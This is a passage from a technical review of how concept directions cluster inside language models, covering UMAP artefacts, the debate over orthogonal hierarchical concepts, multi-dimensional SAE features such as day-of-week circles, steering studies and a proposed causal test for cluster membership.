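UMAP, which Luo and colleagues used to draw their map of 10,000 words, can make weak groups look much stronger. It links each atom to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The closest neighbour gets a link of strength 1 however far away it is, and UMAP scales the other links so that the total strength of the links is about the same for every atom.

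UMAP keeps the order of the neighbours but discards much of the information about how close they are. As a result, a random direction whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.06 starts with as strong a link to that neighbour as "supper" would have to "Supper".

The layout algorithm then places the atoms on the page, pulling linked atoms together and pushing others apart. This can turn a slight thinning of the cloud into a clear gap. With a small number of neighbours, even a cloud with no clusters may break into separate groups. The sizes of the groups and the distances between them mean little.

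One can check a map by making a second map from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If the second map has similar islands, the islands in the first are not evidence of groups. Remaking the first map with different random starts and numbers of neighbours shows which islands are stable.

But a cluster that stays stable on the map could still be a distortion, so the final check should use the original space. For example, PaCE's map has a clear boundary between countries and cities. To test it, one can find each country's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and count the countries and cities among them. If countries clearly outnumber cities, after allowing for how many of each the word list contains, the boundary reflects the directions themselves.

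### Human categories

Clusters that pass these tests may still not match the categories people use. AMI can measure the match if people have already sorted the same words. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using data from classic psychology experiments that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered the words' embeddings from a range of language models and found that the clusters matched the human categories much better than chance. BERT did as well as or better than some much larger models.

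Agreement was much weaker on typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider something. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model represented birds as people do, "robin" would be closer than "penguin" to "bird". The models' similarities correlated only modestly with these ratings.

The two results are compatible because AMI depends only on which items are grouped together. A cluster of "robin", "sparrow" and "penguin" gets full credit even if "penguin" is at its centre. So broad agreement with human categories is weak evidence that the distances within a cluster match what people would expect.

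Agreement with human categories doesn't rule out the earlier explanations either. Texts about birds share vocabulary, so clusters made from word counts should also agree with those categories. The useful measure is how much better clusters made from the atoms agree with them.

### Are hierarchical concepts at right angles?

A dispute over how models represent categories and subcategories shows how much conclusions can depend on the choice of control. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, where each token in the vocabulary has an "unembedding" vector. A token's probability increases with the dot product between this vector and the final activation.

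As with word vectors, the angles between these vectors depend partly on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues therefore choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a text is in English or French and whether its subject is male or female, are at right angles. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product and estimate the coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors.

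They then reason that adding a vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. They prove that, if such vectors exist, the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector must be at right angles to the "animal" vector.

For example, let animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 0.5) and bird = (1, −0.5). These vectors have different lengths, unlike the concept directions used so far. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 0.5), which is perpendicular to animal. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.6 because they both contain the animal vector. In this picture, related categories cluster because each is the parent category plus a detail of its own.

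Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet. Each group covers a concept and everything below it in the hierarchy, and includes at least 50 tokens from the model's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each group and found that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

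In their December 2024 critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on emotion words, on categories filled with unrelated objects, and on an untrained unembedding matrix. All three tests produced plots like the published ones. The researchers conclude that the results are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimensionality.

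The critique is convincing about one part of the theory. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories such as mammals, birds and fish as the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex. But three random points almost always form a triangle too, so seeing one in a plot isn't evidence that the arrangement reflects the categories' meaning.

The emotion words are weaker evidence. Golechha and colleagues object that "joy" words are at right angles to "sadness", although opposites should point in opposite directions. But in Park and colleagues' theory, the "sadness" vector represents only whether a word belongs to that category, so words outside it, including "joy" words, should have a dot product of zero with the vector. The change from "sadness" to "joy" is represented by the difference between their vectors, and the change from "joy" to "sadness" by the same difference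 reversed.

### Nested word lists

High dimensionality alone can't explain the right angle between a parent and the step to its child. If the vectors for parent and child were random, equally long and at right angles to each other, the step (child minus parent) would point partly away from the parent, and the cosine between the step and the parent would be −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each real parent with a randomly chosen category, the cosines were also far from zero.

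The better explanation is that the word lists are nested, so that every word in the list for "mammal" is also in the list for "animal". Golechha and colleagues show why this matters with an invented hierarchy. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The first three are "bleggs", and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, its dot products with a and with itself are both 1/3, so the difference between the lant and blegg vectors is at right angles to the blegg vector.

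(Golechha and colleagues use the sum of a, b and c instead of the average. The dot product is then −2, so the example needs the average to work.)

This example doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Park and colleagues give the same explanation in the February 2025 version of their paper, which doesn't cite the critique but includes relevant controls. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the categories lost their meaning but the right angles remained.

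They then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's list was no longer fully contained in the parent's. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. The drop with shuffled vectors is about what one would expect, since the cosine for averages of random vectors is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many.

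This answers the critique well, but maybe not completely. Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms to the word lists. If they sampled individual tokens, as their description suggests, the child's sample could contain "dog" and the parent's "Dog". The real vectors for these forms are probably similar, so the lists would still be partly nested. Shuffling removes that similarity, which makes the control look worse than it would in a fair comparison.

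The effect could be large. If every word had four forms with identical vectors, the expected cosine for a parent twice the size of its child would be about −0.09 instead of −0.24, even in a meaningless hierarchy. A better test would keep all forms of a word together when sampling and include invented categories made from real words, as in the critique, but with the 70% samples.

In the real data, sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" had clearly similar vectors. After shuffling, the sibling vectors were almost at right angles, while parent and child vectors stayed similar because their lists were nested. The similarity between siblings therefore can't come from the lists alone.

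Park and colleagues also report that adding the step from "plant" to "animal" raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changes the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. This adds little to the geometric result, although it resembles an experiment on the model's behaviour, because in the final layer the change depends only on dot products between the vectors and so is the same for every text. The vectors were also fitted to the full word lists, including the words in the comparison. Individual pairs of a mammal and a reptile varied more than the small average suggests, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

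### What the causal inner product adds

The right angles depend on whitening, since without it the cosines between parents and the steps to their children were not close to zero. This is a problem only if whitening creates the pattern by itself. The shuffled 70% samples were whitened too, and they suggest that it doesn't.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that an SAE trained on unembedding vectors learned no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first, which provides some independent support for these coordinates. But whitening may help simply because it stops a few high-variance directions from dominating training. In that case, the result wouldn't show that angles in these coordinates measure causal independence.

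*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. This is weak evidence on its own, because random directions also give values near zero. Values clearly farther from zero than those from shuffled data are more informative.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) offer an explanation that combines parts of both sides' arguments. They found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, and that this association weakens roughly exponentially with distance. For a small hierarchy of organisms, their fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words. If the dot products between word vectors followed this curve, the cosine would be 0.29 for "animal" and "bird", which are one step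 apart, and 0.08 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart.

They prove that, in an idealised hierarchy, the largest principal components of such vectors separate broad categories, and later components separate finer ones. One component depends only on a word's level in the hierarchy. The next separates animals from plants, and two more separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. This resembles the nested patterns that Zhao and Thrampoulidis found.

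Nava and Wyart looked for this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, using many 15-word hierarchies sampled from WordNet. Both matched the theory much better than shuffled vectors did, and for Gemma this was true with and without whitening. They also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The steps from parent to child were again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent, while shuffling the parents moved the cosines well away from zero.

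The hierarchical pattern seems to be real, but word co-occurrence is enough to produce it. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful for the model's function but is not driven by it. Their results don't establish this, because a language model is trained to predict words, which makes the statistics of words hard to separate from the demands of the task. The study also leaves out words with several meanings, and the theory covers word2vec-style vectors, not the training of a transformer.

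### Inside the model

Park and colleagues point out that their whitening method works only for the final layer, whereas PaCE's atoms come from 19 internal layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks for hierarchy in activations from internal layers. It finds that the information is concentrated in a subspace, which performs best at about 150–250 dimensions. The subspaces for places and people are largely different but have similar internal structure.

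Directions in these small subspaces overlap more by chance than directions in the full space. Two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07 in 200 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096. A baseline that uses the model's full number of dimensions would make ordinary overlaps within the subspace look surprising.

*HiPACE* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing families of concepts from WordNet, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, with control families of the same size whose siblings are chosen at random. The random families come from the same model and SAE, so anisotropy affects both kinds of family.

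The test concerns when an SAE should use one shared atom for a family instead of a separate atom for each member. If k members are active and each separate atom adds λ to the loss, separate atoms add λk in total. A shared atom adds only λ, but if each member is at squared distance α² from the family's shared direction, it also leaves an error of α²k. The shared atom therefore gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). With four active members and α² = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4.

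Families whose members differ little have a low threshold, so their shared direction should match the SAE's atoms especially well compared with the members' own directions. The threshold should therefore correlate negatively with the shared direction's advantage. In families not used to design the measure, the correlation after controlling for family size was −0.605 across 75 families at layer 6 of Pythia-160M and −0.914 across 41 families at layer 11.

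None of 500 sets of random families gave such a strong correlation at either layer (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 sets). A different measure at layer 11 showed no significant difference from chance (p = 0.108). Real families therefore have some structure that random groups of the same size lack, but it does not show up on every measure.

The original plan used another measure, based on which SAE atom responded most strongly to each family member. It gave a correlation of +0.41, but the plan required −0.6 or lower. The researchers traced this to an effect of family size, developed the new measure on 50 families, and fixed its definition before testing the remaining families. This is a reasonable response to a failed prediction, but it makes replication on another model more important.

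The random families also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to meaning. Real siblings may be more alike in spelling, frequency or depth in the hierarchy. For example, "blueberry" and "strawberry" share an ending as well as a category. Replacing each sibling with an unrelated word of similar spelling, frequency and depth would test whether the family structure depends on meaning.

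## What closeness says about how the model works

Suppose that PaCE's food cluster passes every test in the previous section. "Coffee", "supper" and "whisky" are closer than chance, shared vocabulary or anisotropy can explain, and people agree that the words belong together. Someone who then says that the model organises these concepts by meaning could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
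|---|---|
| The directions are close | Cosines clearly above those in the null models |
| Related information can be decoded there | A classifier that reads only the cluster's subspace recognises food in new texts, and does so better than one that reads an equally large subspace elsewhere |
| The model uses this information | Changing the activation within the subspace changes the model's output more than an equally large change elsewhere |
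| The use matches the human meaning | The output changes in the ways that "food" predicts, in many contexts, while unrelated behaviour stays the same |

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the claims below it. The food directions could be close, and a classifier could recognise food from them, even if nothing in the later layers depended on them. Or the later layers could use them only to predict the layout of a recipe, which is much narrower than what people mean by food.

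*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a working standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode its content and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. The standard has no requirement about closeness.

### Close but opposite

We can't tell how two concepts are related from their closeness alone. "Hot" and "cold", for example, fit into many of the same sentences, since soup, weather and baths can be either. If words that follow the same contexts get similar vectors, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue, "hot" and "cold" should be close even though they mean opposite things.

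Here is an invented example with three coordinates:

| Atom | Temperature | Hot (+) or cold (−) | Danger | Cosine with "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold | 0.96 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Scalding | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

"Cold" and "scalding" are equally close to "hot" by cosine similarity, and a clustering algorithm would probably group all three. The opposition between "hot" and "cold" appears only in the second coordinate. Finding it requires examining the differences between the directions or what the model does with them.

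The same kind of linear formula can fit synonyms and antonyms about equally well, so a good fit doesn't settle what a relation means either. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave six language models prompts with five example pairs, such as words and their antonyms. They then tested whether a linear formula could predict the answer word's activation from the activations of the question word and the separator between them, one principal component at a time. In Pythia-12B, the three best components had an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.96 for antonyms and 0.97 for synonyms. Shuffling the answers reduced both to 0.01.

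Those regressions don't test causation, but Lee and Vijayan did intervene on three other tasks, such as matching countries with capitals. Changing the activation along the best-fitting components altered the answer in at least 70% of trials in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, compared with at most 25% for the worst-fitting components. This suggests that the best-fitting components matter for the task. But because any new answer counted as a change, it doesn't show that they encode the relation between a country and its capital.

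### Strong signals and weak ones

A model can also compute something reliably even when the result makes up only a small part of the activation. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this in a controlled experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a small network to report two independent yes-or-no properties of lists of zeros and ones. One property was easy because a linear function of the input could compute it, while the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for lists it had not seen in training.

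The last layer before the output served the same purpose for both properties, a simple linear classification, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one.

If each property is true half the time and shifts the activation along its own axis, these shares imply that two inputs that differ only in the easy property are about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart as two that differ only in the hard one. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters would therefore split the inputs by the easy property, and anyone who took the clusters as a list of what the network computes would miss the hard property.

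Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis measures whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in another. By this measure, networks trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks.

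The order of learning partly explains why simple properties take up more of the variance than hard ones. Networks tend to learn simple properties first, and properties learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear property can also be computed in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. Properties that are more common in the training data also take up more of the variance.

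These networks are small and were trained on artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks. In a language model, a simple and frequent distinction such as topic could have the largest effect on the distances between activations, even if the model computes irony or the truth of a claim just as reliably but represents it with a much weaker signal. PaCE's atoms would have this bias too, even though they all have length 1, because the extraction keeps the direction along which a word's differences vary most. A missing cluster is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a category, and a prominent cluster may only reflect a property that was easy to learn.

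Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Distances between the encrypted values reveal almost nothing about their content, yet the calculation gives the right answer.

### Several atoms for one feature

A cluster may also consist of pieces of a single feature that needs more than one dimension, as the curved shapes mentioned earlier do.

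Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used clustering to look for multi-dimensional features. They reasoned that if a model represents the days of the week as positions on a circle, an SAE could reconstruct the circle from two atoms that span its plane, but most days would need both atoms active. The sparsity penalty favours a larger set of atoms that point to different parts of the circle, so that fewer are active at once. Neighbouring atoms in this set have high cosine similarity, so clustering should group the set together.

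For example, let seven atoms each combine a part shared by all days with an equally long part that points to one of seven evenly spaced positions on a circle. The cosines are then:

| Steps apart | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday and Tuesday | 0.81 |
| 2 | Monday and Wednesday | 0.39 |
| 3 | Monday and Thursday | 0.05 |

If we link every pair of day directions with a cosine above 0.5, only neighbouring days are linked, but those links join all seven into one cluster. The cluster includes both "Monday" and "Thursday", although they are almost at right angles. The seven directions span only three dimensions, and together they encode the value of one variable, the day of the week.

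Engels and colleagues applied this approach to SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, while dog breeds might be features that are never active together. A circle cannot be split either way, because one coordinate restricts the other and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven days.

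Bhalla and colleagues extend this to other curved shapes, which they call concept manifolds, and distinguish two ways an SAE can represent them. In "capture", the same small set of atoms spans the whole shape and is active everywhere on it. In "tiling", each atom covers only one region. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many atoms it took to rebuild the shapes for concepts such as days, colours and temperatures. Reconstruction kept improving as atoms were added well beyond each shape's number of dimensions, so the SAEs had not found compact sets. Most SAEs covered the years with some atoms that respond to the final digit, and so are active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

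The cosine between two atoms may not show whether they belong to the same shape. Atoms that capture a plane can be at right angles to each other, and atoms that tile a curve can point in different directions when they cover distant parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at when atoms are active. They fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each atom's activity depends on each other atom's after accounting for all the rest. The estimate is positive for atoms that fire together and negative for atoms that exclude each other, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would. A value far from zero in either direction suggests that two atoms belong to the same shape.

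In a comparison of five similarity measures, these numbers and a simpler measure of joint firing grouped the atoms correctly, while cosines did not. The test was small, with three atoms for each of three shapes. Engels and colleagues did find circles using cosines, though they were unsure why they had not found more features they could interpret. Using cosines probably reveals some of these shapes and misses others.

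Tiling could be one reason why SAEs trained from different random starts learn different atoms, because many sets can cover the same curve.

### Whether the model uses the circle

Engels and colleagues tested the circles by changing activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They fitted a linear map from the activation of "Monday" to a position on a circle, moved that position to another day's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the models towards the answer for the other day almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one from a question about that day.

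They also tried the plane found by clustering SAE atoms, which connects the geometry and the behaviour more directly. The score is the model's rating of the original answer minus its rating of the new one, so a negative score means the model rated the new answer higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, changing the position in this plane gave a score of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted to the task itself. When they used the layer-8 planes at layer 6, the scores were −2.32 for the SAE plane and 0.03 for the fitted circle. This is causal evidence that a cluster of atoms can mark out a subspace the model uses.

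GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 arithmetic questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. So a circle in the activations doesn't guarantee that a model can do arithmetic with it.

Later work also complicates the result for larger models. In *Arithmetic in the wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) conclude that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite this as evidence that a model can arrange concepts in a circle without using the circle for the computation. Llama's use of base-10 addition may still be compatible with the interventions, if later layers get the question's starting day from the circle and the addition happens elsewhere.

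Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days on the circle have meaning. They found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

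They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation of "Wednesday" halfway to that of a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large change along a direction that lies outside the circle and separates early from late times moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day near the word "Wednesday", but apparently not by position on the circle.

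The effect of moving the activation also depended on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved it steadily round the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed the output more smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues also report smooth changes in the output when they steer between the centres of concepts such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday". Their result shows a causal effect, but it is weak evidence that the points between the centres have meanings of their own.

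Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. They acknowledge that days are discrete, so colours or temperatures could behave differently. Low sensitivity also may not reliably mark the activations that a model normally produces. The time-of-day test is more convincing because it compares changes of equal size.

### Steering into a category

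Circles are a special case. For ordinary categories such as animals, some evidence comes from a memory test in which psychologists ask people to name as many animals as they can. People tend to name several from one group, such as farm animals, and then switch to another. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, gave this test to five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the models also produced animals in runs from the same group.

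They used the Jacobian lens to estimate, from an earlier layer, how likely the model was to produce each word. Among the 25 highest-ranked words at each point, they counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models tested with the lens, the count predicted switches better than the number of unnamed animals in the whole category did. This part is correlational, so the falling count may only accompany whatever causes the switch.

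Two further experiments were causal:

- **Steering into a chosen category.** Adding the direction for a category word such as "water" could make the next animal come from that category. In Gemma-2-9B this happened in up to 45% of trials. An average of the directions for the category's members reached 68%, but it worked best in the last layers, where it may simply make those names more likely.
- **Steering towards or away from switching.** A direction that predicted switches in general raised Gemma-2-9B's switching rate from 29% to 70% when added at layer 26, and lowered it to 7% when subtracted. Random directions of the same length served as a control. The effect varied a lot between models and layers.

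The result for category words is the most relevant here. A push towards "water" brought up water animals, which suggests a working link between a category and its members. But Leckie and colleagues describe a random control only for the general switching direction. They also do not test whether members closer to the category word respond more strongly, so the link might not depend on closeness.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) uses closeness to choose which SAE features to steer with. Standard methods choose the features whose activity differs most between wanted and unwanted texts. Liu and colleagues keep some of these as a core and fill the remaining places with the core features' nearest neighbours by cosine, taken from a larger pool of high-scoring features. They give less weight to neighbours farther from the core.

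They tried this with four selection methods on three tasks, such as making text less toxic, in Llama 2 7B and Gemma-2-2B. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5. In a separate test on toxicity, adding neighbours beat adding random features from the same pool by 2.0 to 6.1 points.

This is causal evidence that neighbours are useful for steering, but simple geometry could explain why. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.5 to a core feature adds half its own length along that feature's direction, while a random feature adds little on average. The neighbours may therefore help by strengthening the steering in the core's direction. The comparison does not include steering with the core alone at greater strength, which would test this.

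Many of the neighbours also have no obvious connection in meaning. These examples come from the toxicity task in Gemma-2-2B, with the features' automatic labels shortened:

| Core feature | Neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Differing values in relationships | Women's health at work | 0.54 |
| Differing values in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.44 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation for pauses or changes in tone | 0.44 |
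| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration or dissatisfaction | 0.28 |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and negative emotions | 0.20 |

Anger and profanity, the pair with the most obvious connection, have the lowest cosine in the table. It is below 0.24, the threshold Liu and colleagues use to rule out chance, although that threshold is strict. Some labels may be wrong, and a search of the whole dictionary might find better neighbours.

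### Two readings of a cluster

The best argument for interpreting clusters as semantic structure is based on how a network computes. Later layers process an activation largely by taking its dot products with learned weight vectors. If two concept directions of length 1 have cosine ρ, their dot products with any weight vector of length 1 differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.32 for a cosine of 0.95. Whatever the model learns to do with "supper" will therefore partly carry over to "dinner", unless some weights pick out the difference. On this view, the model generalises from one concept to related ones because their directions are close, and it would be surprising if a structure that so often matches human categories had no effect on the output.

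Supporters can add that clusters also appear in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which use no word list. Clustering SAE features revealed the circle for days of the week, and moving activations within the circle's plane changed the model's answers. Word co-occurrence can produce the same geometry, but that doesn't count against this reading, because the origin of a structure doesn't determine its function.

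The opposing argument starts from the same formula, which sets only a loose limit at the cosines typical of neighbours. At a cosine of 0.5, the limit is 1, as large as the directions themselves. In the example with "hot" and "cold", a weight vector along the second coordinate gives 0.28 for one and −0.28 for the other, and later layers can amplify that difference into opposite answers. The experiments with days suggest that this happens, because equal movements had very unequal effects. The model's output depends on which differences the later weights amplify, and cosines between concept directions contain no information about those weights.

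The clusters also depend on researchers' choices. The cosines change with the coordinates, the number of neighbours changes with the size of the SAE, and the strongest groups may reflect what was easy to learn. Most of the causal evidence concerns particular directions or planes. Intervening on "water" can show that the direction for "water" matters, but not that its distance from "shark" does. PaCE's removal of a violence cluster doesn't establish whether such distances matter either.

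The argument from dot products is strong for near-duplicates but weakens quickly as cosine similarity falls. It guarantees little about the pairs in most of the interesting claims, such as the claim that "coffee" and "whisky" belong to one category. For those pairs, the disagreement is about whether cluster membership predicts anything that distance alone does not, which an experiment could settle.

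### A causal test

The test is to push an activation along one member of a cluster and see whether its neighbours respond more than equally distant concepts outside the cluster. None of the studies above makes this comparison. For a PaCE cluster, it could go as follows:

1. Choose a member, such as "coffee", and a neighbour from the same cluster, such as "whisky". Suppose their cosine is 0.6.
2. Find an atom outside the cluster whose cosine with "coffee" is also 0.6, with the same sign. It should match "whisky" in word frequency and in how well it detects its concept. For very tight clusters there may be no such atom, but subspace clusters often contain members that are far apart, which makes matching easier.
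3. Write test sentences for "whisky" and for the outside concept in which the next word depends on the concept. Leave out the concept words and any vocabulary from the scenarios used to extract the atoms. Write down the predicted effects in advance.
4. Add a multiple of the "coffee" direction to the activation at an early layer, while keeping the activation within the range found in ordinary text. Pushing near the output would mostly test which words the direction makes more likely.
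5. Measure how much the log-odds of the relevant next words change. Repeat with the opposite sign, several strengths and random directions of the same length.
6. Do this for many members of many clusters. Then shuffle the cluster labels among pairs with similar cosines to see how large a gap between neighbours and outsiders arises by chance.

The matching in step 2 is essential because it prevents the atoms' overlap with the push from explaining a difference in the results. A push of length 2 along "coffee" immediately raises the dot product with both other atoms by 1.2, so any consistent gap in the results must come from how the rest of the model uses the directions.

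| Effect on the neighbour | Effect on the outside concept | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Cluster membership predicts more than distance does |
| Large | Equally large | Closeness matters, but the cluster's boundary does not |
| Small | Small | The model makes little use of closeness at this layer |
| Negative | Small | The two members are competing alternatives |

Pairs such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", or "hot" and "cold", should give the result in the last row. Pushing the model towards "hot" should make it more likely to mention temperature but less likely to call the soup cold. For such pairs, the prediction in step 3 has to include how the concepts are related as well as the strength of the effect, because the relation can't be read from the cosine.
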